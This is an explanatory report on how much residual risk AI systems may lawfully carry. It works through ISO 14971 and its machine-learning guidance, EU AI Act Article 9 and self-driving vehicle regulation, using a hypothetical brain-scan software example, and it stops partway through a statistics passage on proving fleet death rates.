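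The company then describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates the risk of each hazardous situation. It can split the probability of harm into the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and the probability that it then leads to harm. Here the hazardous situation is a bleed that neither the software nor the second reader has found. It occurs 20 times per 100,000 scans and leads to serious harm one time in five, which gives the four people harmed.

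The company must reduce risks in the same order as in Guide 51: safer design, then protective measures, then information for users. The second reader counts as information if the manual merely asks hospitals to have someone reread the scans, but as a protective measure if the software won't close a case until a second person has recorded a finding. The company must verify that the control is in place and works, so it needs evidence that readers catch three quarters of the missed bleeds. It must also check that the control hasn't created new risks, such as delays while cases wait for a reader.

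Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating what a device's risk would be without a control that is always part of its design. If the second reading is built into the software, the company's file might therefore give the risk as four and omit that it would be sixteen without that reading. Skipping the estimate saves work when the control is a plastic cover over a live wire. For AI, it leaves out a figure that a hospital could use to see how much it is relying on tired people to do a tedious job well.

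Four is more than three, so the missed bleeds fail the criterion and the company has to look for further controls. If none is practicable, it may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, gathering data and published studies to determine whether the device's benefits outweigh the residual risk.

The company can accept the missed bleeds despite its own limit if its trial supports the earlier figure of 30 people spared serious harm. A draft of ISO's guidance, quoted in Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, warns against "purely theoretical risks and benefits" and calls for objective evidence. The quality of the trial therefore matters a great deal. If radiologists in the trial hospitals were unusually slow, the software may spare far fewer people serious harm elsewhere.

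If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the company can change the device or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. Otherwise it must abandon development.

ISO 14971 calls for this analysis only when an individual risk fails the criteria, but some regulators want it for every risk (Outsourced Pharma, 2021). Sources also disagree about how well the standard matches European medical device law, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* describes a divergence, because ISO's guidance lets a manufacturer leave negligible risks alone and the law does not. Van Vroonhoven sees no difference in content between the two. A manufacturer can satisfy both by writing the stricter rule into its own criteria, which ISO 14971 allows, but one that meets only the standard's minimum could fall short of the law as NAMSA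 reads it.

### The overall remainder, and what follows

Once the company has accepted each risk separately, it must evaluate the overall residual risk. The software's four hazards harm 4, 3, 4 and 2 people per 100,000 scans. Two of them, including the delays to patients whose scans wait behind flagged ones, exceeded the limit of three and passed only after a benefit-risk analysis. Both analyses relied on the same 30 patients. A company that never added up its risks could keep using those 30 patients to justify each new hazard.

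In the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers first compared the overall residual risk with their criteria, and considered benefits only if the risk didn't meet them. Van Vroonhoven says it was unclear which criteria they should use and which risks they should include. In the 2019 edition, manufacturers make a single evaluation, weighing all residual risks together against the benefits. The method and criteria must be in the risk management plan, and the criteria can differ from those for individual risks.

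The software harms 13 people and prevents harm to 30, so it narrowly passes the test of preventing at least twice as many harms as it causes. If it actually prevented harm to only 24 people, it would fail. The company would then need more controls, a narrower intended use, or a different product.

After accepting the overall risk, the company must tell users about any significant residual risks. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this disclosure from safety information, which tells people what to do. For example, "Have a second reader check every scan" is safety information, while "With a second reader, about 2% of bleeds still go undetected" is disclosure. The disclosure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software.

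Before the product goes on sale, the company reviews whether it carried out its plan and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. People with the appropriate authority sign the resulting report. ISO leaves the decision to use a device on a particular patient outside the standard, because it may depend on the patient's condition and wishes. A patient offered a surgical implant therefore has a chance to refuse the residual risk. This offers much less protection when software reads every scan in an emergency department, where unconscious patients cannot refuse.

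Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must actively collect information about it and similar products, including from users. It must act if it finds a new hazard, a risk is no longer acceptable, the benefits no longer outweigh the overall residual risk, or the state of the art has changed. For example, the manufacturer might learn that second readers now catch only half of the software's misses, or that a competitor's product misses half as many bleeds. Either finding would require it to reassess the risk it had accepted, and perhaps to change software that hospitals already use.

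### Guidance for machine learning

In 2020 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, and BSI concluded in a joint paper that manufacturers needed help applying ISO 14971 to AI. AAMI published a first version of that guidance in 2022. According to Barbella (2023), it was the first AI-related guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration recognised. In 2023 AAMI and BSI issued the guidance as AAMI TIR34971 in the United States and BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain, with the same technical content.

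In June 2026, ISO published its own version, ISO/TS 24971-2, which draws on the AAMI document (ISO, 2026). BSI's catalogue still listed the British document as current that month. None of these documents adds requirements to ISO 14971 or changes its process. They help manufacturers find hazards that someone used to ordinary devices might overlook. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that manufacturers often identify risks from experience with similar devices, and that they may lack such experience with AI.

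One such hazard is a model that works well on average but badly for one group of patients. *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024) reports van Vroonhoven's example of a model trained only on men, which may make incorrect predictions for women. A model can also learn to rely on an irrelevant feature. BSI describes an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies that had learned to look for snow, because the wolf photographs often had snow in the background.

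Suppose the company trained its software mostly on scans from elderly patients. Of the 1,000 people with a bleed, 100 are under 40, and they account for two of the four who suffer serious harm. Their risk is 2 in 100, compared with 2 in 900 for the rest, so a younger patient with a bleed is nine times as likely to suffer serious harm. The overall figure of four doesn't reveal this. The guidance gives the company good reason to look for such differences, but a bad result for one group would count as a failure only if the company had set a separate criterion for each group.

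The company could also restrict the intended use to patients over 40. That would improve its figures, but busy hospitals might well use the software on younger patients anyway. Under ISO 14971 the company has to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", so stating the restriction in the manual shouldn't be enough.

Manufacturers must also consider overtrust, where people rely on a tool even when they have reason to doubt it. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023) summarises the causes listed by AAMI: users may have too much confidence in the tool, have too little in themselves, underestimate the risk, or have too much work to check the output. Overtrust can also grow with experience. A radiologist who checked the software's output carefully during a three-month trial may be less careful after two years in which it was nearly always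 right.

This becomes more important when the model changes after approval. AAMI suggests that manufacturers of systems that keep learning should validate them continuously and be able to restore an earlier version if performance falls outside set limits. ISO distinguishes occasional retraining from continuous learning, in which the model changes with each new patient's data. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the new specification, manufacturers should now decide in their risk management plans what will trigger retraining, when to restore an earlier version, and how often to check for drift.

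Suppose the company retrains the software, and it now misses 60 bleeds per 100,000 scans instead of 80. If second readers still catch three quarters of the missed bleeds, 15 go undetected and three people suffer serious harm, one fewer than before. But if the readers trust the improved software more and catch only half, 30 go undetected and six people suffer serious harm, so the residual risk rises even though the model has improved. To detect this, the company needs to test the model and the readers together.

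NSF welcomes the ISO specification but finds that it rarely defines what level of a problem is unacceptable or how manufacturers should measure it. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting drift but gives little detail about them. The specification also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers that boundary hard to draw because these technologies are also machine learning models, and some devices combine them with older methods. The hospital's report-drafting tool, which sometimes describes bleeds that aren't there, would fall outside the guidance if it counted as a medical device.

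### Can a good process accept any level of risk?

A company could follow every step of ISO 14971 and still sell a dangerous product, because the standard requires manufacturers to set objective acceptance criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the software company had set its limit at 50 serious harms per 100,000 scans, the risk of missed bleeds would have been accepted without a benefit-risk analysis. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the organisation set the level. On this view, the standards mainly ensure that a company documents its decision properly, even if the decision is bad.

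ISO's introduction to the standard, *What is ISO 14971:2019?*, explains that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the device and its intended use. As with NIST, this is a sound reason not to set a single number, since a risk that is reasonable for a heart operation would be unacceptable for a thermometer.

A manufacturer's freedom to set its own criteria also has limits. The manufacturer must base them on regulations, relevant standards and the state of the art, so a limit of 50 would be hard to defend if competing products harmed five. It must weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits, however lenient its other criteria are, and in many countries it must satisfy a regulator before it can sell the device. The objection is much stronger against ISO/IEC 42001, which has no equivalent of the overall benefit test and which an organisation can adopt for systems that no regulator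 examines.

Other standards can supply the missing numbers. In wording from the first edition of its guidance on ISO 14971, ISO (2020) gives the example of leakage current, the small current that can escape from electrical equipment into a patient's body. An international standard sets limits for it, and a manufacturer that meets them can presume that the remaining risk is acceptable unless objective evidence, such as accident reports or recalls, shows otherwise. Experts from many countries have reviewed and voted on those limits, which makes them much harder to loosen than a limit one company sets for itself.

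The makers of brain-scan software are unlikely to find a similar limit for missed bleeds. An acceptable leakage current can be much the same in Oslo and Nairobi, but an acceptable miss rate depends on who the patients are, how ill they are, and whether a radiologist is available to read the scan. Software that misses 8% of bleeds might save many lives in a hospital with no radiologist at night, but it could do more harm than good in a hospital where excellent radiologists are always on duty and come to rely on it.

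## The EU AI Act: residual risk "judged to be acceptable"

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike NIST's framework and ISO standards, which organisations can usually ignore without penalty. Any company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, even one based elsewhere, will have to reduce the system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable".

The phrase "judged to be acceptable" comes from Article 9 of the Act, which covers risk management. Legislators passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as of July 2026.

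Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes a law with four tiers. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and leaves most AI systems alone. Some systems, including chatbots, face only disclosure requirements. Article 9 applies to the high-risk tier, which includes software that screens job applicants, grades exams, sets credit scores or serves as a safety component in a medical device. The brain-scan software would almost certainly be in this tier. General-purpose models have separate rules and their own code of practice.

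### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the company that makes the software (the provider) must set up, document and maintain a risk management system. Paragraph 2 sets out a process that the provider must repeat throughout the product's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when hospitals use the software as intended. It estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any that emerge from data collected after sale. It then adopts "appropriate and targeted" risk management measures.

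Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so Article 9's list of harms is wider than ISO 14971's in that respect. A hiring program that wrongly rejects qualified women has to pass the same test as software that misses bleeds. The list is also narrower in that it leaves out damage to property and the environment. Article 9 doesn't specify whether "health" includes mental health.

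Misuse means use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour, such as running the software on patients younger than those it is sold for. Paragraph 2 has a small drafting gap because it ties the measures to risks from intended use. A provider that read only that paragraph might conclude that it has to study misuse but need not act on it. That position is hard to defend because paragraph 5 calls for reducing all risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2.

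Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The company therefore doesn't have to answer for a hospital that employs too few radiologists. But some bleeds may be so faint that no current model can detect them and no warning would help. Read literally, paragraph 3 would also exclude the risk from those bleeds, and the company could leave it out of the overall residual risk, even though the patients would suffer just as much. A provider that wants an honest total should count such risks anyway. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which converts the Act into questions for makers of hiring software, includes a request that the provider list the risks it treated as reasonably reducible and the criteria it used to decide.

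Paragraph 4 concerns measures that affect each other. To check whether its software misses more bleeds in one ethnic group, the company needs data on patients' ethnicity, but collecting those data creates a privacy risk. The provider has to strike "an appropriate balance", which the paragraph doesn't define.

Paragraph 5 requires risk management measures to ensure that the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are both judged to be acceptable. The company therefore has to judge each of its four hazards separately, as well as the 13 serious injuries they cause together. The measures follow the same order as in Guide 51. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must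 also consider how much the deployer's staff are likely to know.

Under paragraphs 6 to 8, a provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. This is the closest Article 9 comes to requiring a number. The company might decide that the software may miss no more than 8% of bleeds overall and 10% in any age group. But a limit on missed bleeds isn't a limit on injuries, and Article 9 gives no method for deriving one from the other.

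Under paragraph 9, providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already manages risk under another EU law can combine the two processes under paragraph 10, so a medical device maker, for example, could keep one set of records for both laws.

### Who judges

The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" leaves out who makes the judgement. Other parts of the Act place the duty on providers, so the provider makes it. The compliance questions for hiring software are written on this assumption. The provider first has to explain how it defines "acceptable residual risk", and then how much risk there is.

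Article 9 doesn't set a maximum level of residual risk, provide a method for adding different harms together, or specify whether benefits count. It also doesn't specify how senior or independent the decision-maker must be, or require the company to consult patients or job applicants. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in either the Commission's original impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines.

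The main difference from the NIST framework is that the provider's judgement can be challenged. Many makers of high-risk systems will certify their own products, but an authority can later demand their records and disagree with them. All but the simplest medical devices go through an outside certifier before sale. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. A company that sets its limit at 50 serious injuries therefore takes a legal risk, although there is no published number at which that risk begins.

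*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) also observes that the Act requires an assessment of acceptability without fully settling the principles behind it. The paper distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. Patients may accept the brain-scan software because nobody told them about it, or because no other service is available. Such acceptance is poor evidence that they ought to bear the risk. The paper also treats acceptability as a judgement that people can revise, which fits a risk management process that runs for the life of the product.

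### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then proposed amendments. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the three versions during the negotiations, when the rule on residual risk was paragraph 4.

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final text |
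|---|---|---|---|
| Test for what remains | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

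The final text adopted Parliament's wording on "technically feasible" and on "appropriate and targeted" measures, and its limit on the search to "reasonably foreseeable" risks. It left out the word "reasonably", which Parliament wanted in the acceptability test, and Parliament's proposals on outside involvement and benefits. Paragraph 3, which limits the process to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, came from the Council. The negotiators dropped the Council's proposal to confine the process to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare disasters.

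Fraser and Bello y Villarino drew on the history of medical devices to argue that the Commission's version was unworkable. The Commission had taken the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out that law's definition of it. Under the definition, a manufacturer must reduce risk as far as it can "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". For instance, a surgical tool that cuts with electricity would be safer at low power, but it would no longer cut, so the manufacturer need not lower the power that far. Without the definition, the phrase sets no limit on how far risk must be reduced.

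The Commission had also read "as far as possible" literally in 2010, when it objected to ISO 14971 for treating the phrase much like ALARP and so letting manufacturers consider cost. ISO and the Commission then clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take "economic considerations" into account. An association of the bodies that certify devices reported that its members no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep any cost analysis in a separate document, so companies went on weighing cost but hid it from the people checking their work.

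In practice, manufacturers show that they have reduced risk far enough by pointing to the "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino take to mean something like current good practice in the industry. They worry about who would set that practice for AI. Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition with OpenAI. If other companies copy the leaders, one company's commercial decision could become the legal standard for everyone.

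The certifiers' complaint and the consultants' advice show that the strict rule was unclear and rewarded concealment, which is bad enough in a law meant to promote trust. But they don't show that devices became more dangerous, and manufacturers kept bringing devices to market under the rule, so "unworkable" is slightly too strong. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also concede that strict wording signals to companies that the regulator won't tolerate corner-cutting, while looser wording encourages them to settle every doubt in favour of lower costs.

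Much of their criticism still applies after the change of wording. "Technically feasible" refers to what engineers can do, and a very expensive improvement is still feasible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the phrase partly because the Commission had no record of reading it literally, and partly because Parliament had surrounded it with references to reasonableness that would soften it, but only some of those references reached the final text. A company that wants to consider cost can cite "reasonably mitigated" and "appropriate balance", which gives it a better argument than it would have had under the 2021 draft. It still lacks clear permission to do so, and a cautious lawyer might again suggest a separate document.

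Article 9 no longer mentions the state of the art, but under Article 8 providers must still take it into account when they meet any of the requirements for high-risk systems. The final text disappointed those who wanted regulators and affected people to help set acceptable levels of risk. Negotiators removed the rule's only reference to outside stakeholders.

### Rival readings of "acceptable"

Suppose the company could run three models on each scan instead of one. Missed bleeds would fall from 80 to 60 per 100,000 scans, or from 20 to 15 after the second reader, and one fewer person would suffer serious harm. The change costs €300,000 for every 100,000 scans. The company's economists value the prevention of one such injury, with treatment, lost earnings and suffering, at €200,000. (These figures are invented.)

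Whether the company must make the change depends on how it reads paragraph 5:

- If the test is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the company can leave the software as it is, because €300,000 is more than €200,000.
- If the test is ALARP, it probably has to make the change, since a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.
- If "technically feasible" means what it says, the company has to make the change even if it costs €30 million.

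Teichmann places high-risk systems in the middle band of the British scheme, where risk must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, a system whose risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art measures should not go into use. ALARP also gives companies a point at which they can stop reducing risk, which the phrase "technically feasible" does not.

But Article 9 doesn't mention gross disproportion. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested ALARP to the negotiators as a possible compromise, but the final text doesn't include it. Teichmann offers a sensible way to apply the Act, and an EU court could adopt it, but a company that uses it today is relying on a scholar's proposal.

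The argument for an ordinary cost-benefit test relies on Article 1, which lists support for innovation among the Act's aims. On this view, making a provider spend €300,000 to prevent €200,000 of harm wastes money and may keep useful products off the market. Courts in many countries apply a similar test in negligence cases when they consider whether a precaution was worth its cost. The drafting history is evidence against reading such a test into the Act, because Parliament asked for an explicit weighing of benefits and did not get it. A court may hesitate to put back what the legislators left out.

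Ignoring benefits entirely would be strange, however. Per 100,000 scans, the software seriously harms 13 people and prevents serious harm to 30. If the company may consider only the 13, it will struggle to call those injuries acceptable, and withdrawing the software would leave more people injured. Medical device law lets the company consider the 30 as well. If Article 9 forbade this, the company would have to judge the same 13 injuries by two incompatible rules, in records that paragraph 10 allows it to combine.

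Fraser and Bello y Villarino credit another legal scholar, Schuett, with sensible working definitions of terms that Article 9 leaves undefined. Guide 51 is the natural source for a definition of acceptable risk, because Article 9 closely resembles its cycle of reducing and reassessing risk. If the guide's test of society's current values applies here, a provider can't simply use its own risk tolerance, as it could under the NIST framework. The test would constrain a reckless company but would give less help to a careful one, which would still have to find out what society thinks about missed bleeds.

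Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, researchers at the University of Oxford, make the more basic objection that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The EU promotes the Act as a route to trustworthy AI, but the Act tests whether a system's risks are acceptable. A patient whose scan goes through the software has never seen the company's judgement and doesn't know who made it. Her trust may depend on whether the hospital tells her about the software, whether she can complain, and how the hospital has treated her family before. A company could judge its residual risk correctly and still give her little reason to trust it, or she might trust a product that is appealing but quite dangerous. The objection undermines the claim that a system that passes the acceptability test has earned the public's confidence, but it doesn't undermine the test as a rule about harm.

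### When what remains is a violation of rights

Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy. Such thresholds would be hard to justify.

Suppose 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply for jobs through a hiring program, which wrongly rejects 80 of the women and 30 of the men. The program saves employers a lot of money and finds good candidates a tired recruiter would have overlooked. In an ordinary weighing of benefits and risks, the provider might decide that these gains outweigh the 50 extra rejections of women and accept the remaining risk.

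That ignores whether the people put at risk also benefit, as they can with the software that misses some bleeds. A patient arriving at the hospital doesn't know whether she will be one of the 30 people the software spares or one of the 13 it harms. If the odds are about the same for everyone, the software improves her chances, and she could reasonably agree to its use beforehand. A woman applying for a job has no such reason to agree, because the hiring program lowers her chances compared with an equally qualified man's and the savings go to employers.

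EU law allows some interference with rights. An employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages women if it is necessary for a legitimate aim, and a government can limit privacy if the limit is lawful and proportionate. An interference that fails the relevant test is a violation. Its benefits were already weighed in that test, so the provider can't weigh them again and call the violation an acceptable residual risk. Some rights, such as the right not to suffer degrading treatment, allow no weighing.

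Even if the program is an improvement on human recruiters, who would have unlawfully rejected 100 of the women, the 80 still have a legal complaint. A rule like GAMAB, under which a new system passes if it is overall no worse than the old one, therefore suits brain scans much better than hiring.

No provider could meet a rule that allowed zero chance of a violation, because every hiring method carries some chance of unlawful discrimination. Under a workable rule, a provider could accept a small chance that good tests had missed a pattern of discrimination, but not a pattern that the tests had found and that nobody can justify. Article 9 doesn't make this distinction, and providers would be wise to make it themselves.

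### Duties after acceptance

After the sentence on acceptable residual risk, the Commission's 2021 draft added: "Those residual risks shall be communicated to the user." Paragraph 5 of the final Act omits this sentence and refers instead to the information that Article 13 requires. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, including through misuse.

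So the company has to tell the hospital that the software misses 8% of bleeds and performs worse on old scanners. The AI Act doesn't clearly require the company to disclose that it expects four people per 100,000 to suffer serious harm from missed bleeds, or to explain why it considers that acceptable. A company that follows ISO 14971 will disclose its significant residual risks anyway. Makers of hiring programs have no equivalent practice, so an employer could buy one without learning how much discrimination its maker considered possible.

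Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), using the Act's definition, gives the purpose as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The data go back into the risk management process under paragraph 2, so new evidence can overturn the provider's earlier judgement. Deployers hold much of this evidence, so the Act also requires them to monitor the system in use and tell the provider about problems.

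Some events also call for a report to the authorities. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The last item covers harms that Article 9 leaves out, so a provider may have to report damage that it never had to assess. Article 73 generally gives providers 15 days to report, 10 days after a death, and two days for the most serious disruptions. Accepting a risk beforehand doesn't excuse a provider from reporting the harm. For example, the maker of software that ranks emergency calls may have judged one fatal error a year acceptable, but it must still report a death caused by such an error.

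For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. A missed bleed would therefore be reported to the authorities under device law.

In the definition of a serious incident, the item on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", unlike those on health and property. Read literally, the definition covers even a single unlawful rejection by a hiring program. This gives providers another reason not to plan for a certain amount of discrimination, since they would have to report it when it occurs. Such incidents are harder to detect than injuries, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program turned her down, still less that it would have accepted a man with the same record.

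### Where things stand in December 2026

Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with Article 9. The duty was due to apply to most of them from August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the EU postponed it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, is 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Systems that form part of products covered by other EU safety laws have until 2028, when the Act takes full effect according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

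Teichmann looks to the Commission's 2026 guidelines on high-risk use cases for further help. The Act calls for these guidelines so that companies can tell whether a system counts as high-risk. Companies could then determine from them whether they have to judge residual risk, but not how much of it they may accept.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, that may do more. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public could comment. The formal enquiry began on 7 May 2026, and iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave makers of stand-alone systems about eight months to adopt the standard.

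The draft resembles ISO 14971 more than ISO 31000. CEN-CENELEC define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and they exclude risks to the organisation itself. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. Paragraph 5 leaves open who evaluates whether residual risks are acceptable, and CEN-CENELEC assign that task to the provider.

The draft requires providers to set objective acceptance criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", the same wording as in ISO 14971. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows the attention given to process, with separate procedures for setting the criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, a management policy behind both, and an annex on supporting evidence. The brain-scan company would have to write down its limit and defend it,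 which is more than Article 9 alone clearly demands, but it could still choose the limit itself.

Another annex covers criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". It deals with the scope, strength and character of different rights and with how to assess the extent of an interference. "Interference" is a good choice of word because an interference, unlike a violation, can be lawful. But the annex is informative, which in a standard means it offers guidance without setting requirements.

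Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that standards bodies, dominated by industry and with little experience of human rights, would decide how much risk the public must bear. In the current draft, the standards bodies leave that decision to the provider, whose commercial interest worried Fraser and Bello y Villarino just as much.

The draft has no legal effect yet. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority would then have to show why the provider's judgement was wrong. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first such citation of a standard for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026, for EN 18286 on quality management.

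The text of prEN 18228 could still change. In Germany, DIN accepted public comments until 11 November. Later that month, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

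## Self-driving vehicles: physical injury and numerical limits

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how many injuries are acceptable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which authorities use to approve vehicles that drive themselves with no human ready to take over, suggests a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation in a footnote. Regulators have much more data to compare a driverless car with than they have for a hiring program, because police forces have recorded road deaths and injuries for decades. Even so, no company has to meet the footnote's figure, and the UN and the UK have chosen not to set one.

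### What counts as safe enough

Engineers mostly work towards the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 21448 applies this goal to harm that a car causes without anything breaking, such as when its cameras don't recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Under a related standard, ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. As with Guide 51, the engineer still has to find out what those moral standards are.

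The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk more precisely, as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to GAMAB, and it would allow a car that is exactly as dangerous as ordinary traffic, which includes drunk drivers. But the regulation also directs manufacturers to consider data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" when they set their acceptance criteria, which is a higher standard.

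The result can depend on the baseline, as it does with the brain-scan software. A car that killed fewer people than average drivers do, but more than careful drivers do, would meet the EU's definition.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The phrase comes from the legal test for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department's draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), propose that the vehicles need only match such drivers. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding more than the UN does would delay cars that could prevent injuries. Some of the people it consulted thought this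 unambitious for a machine that never gets tired.

The UN's draft regulation, as the Department for Transport quotes it, also requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", though only "as a general concept". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of a parallel UN text, notes that the text sets no single pass mark for performance.

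Some of these rules are not yet law. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But the regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale will not count as adopted if more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The parallel text is for countries including the United States, which can decline to adopt it if they explain why, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The British government plans to put its final principles to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

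The EU regulation has been in force since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026 but did not change the footnote.

### A number in a footnote

Based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, the footnote suggests that one death per ten million hours "could be considered" as a criterion for bringing a driverless vehicle to market. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

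The figure covers all deaths in operation, unlike the aviation limit, which applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. If a company ran 10,000 driverless taxis for 3,000 hours a year each, the fleet would operate for 30 million hours a year. A fleet exactly at the limit would then cause an average of three deaths a year.

The European Transport Safety Council objected to a draft of the regulation because it let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. It wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they met it. The final text still lets manufacturers set the criteria, but an approval authority has to be satisfied with their evidence. Once it is, the residual risk "is deemed to be acceptable" for the vehicle to enter service, though the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. This is a stronger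 check than the AI Act provides for most high-risk systems, because a public body can refuse approval before the vehicle is on the road.

The regulation is much more exact about particular collisions. A driverless car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore meet this requirement and still be going 30 km/h when it hits a child who runs out from behind a van. However, a more general rule calls for the car to anticipate hidden pedestrians.

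For vehicles that cut in front of the car, the limit comes from braking physics. The car must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is greater than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is its braking deceleration, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. The regulation assumes values of 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for an ordinary car. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, that gives

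16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds

If another driver cuts in front of a bus with standing passengers less than 3.63 seconds before a collision would occur, the regulation accepts that a crash may happen, because hard braking would throw people to the floor. A manufacturer can use different assumptions if it documents them and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

These rules make part of the residual risk concrete, but they don't limit how often people step out from behind vans or drivers cut in. A car could pass every test and still kill more people than the footnote suggests, because it too often meets situations the tests don't cover.

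### Proving one death in ten million hours

A company that wants to use the footnote's figure has to show that its cars meet it. Assume that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no deaths in n hours is then e^(−λn). A fleet that has driven n hours without a death could still have a high death rate and have been lucky, so statisticians look for the rate at which such luck would have had only a 5% chance:

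e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. To bring it down to one in ten million, the company needs

n = 3 × 10,000,000 = 30,000,000 hours

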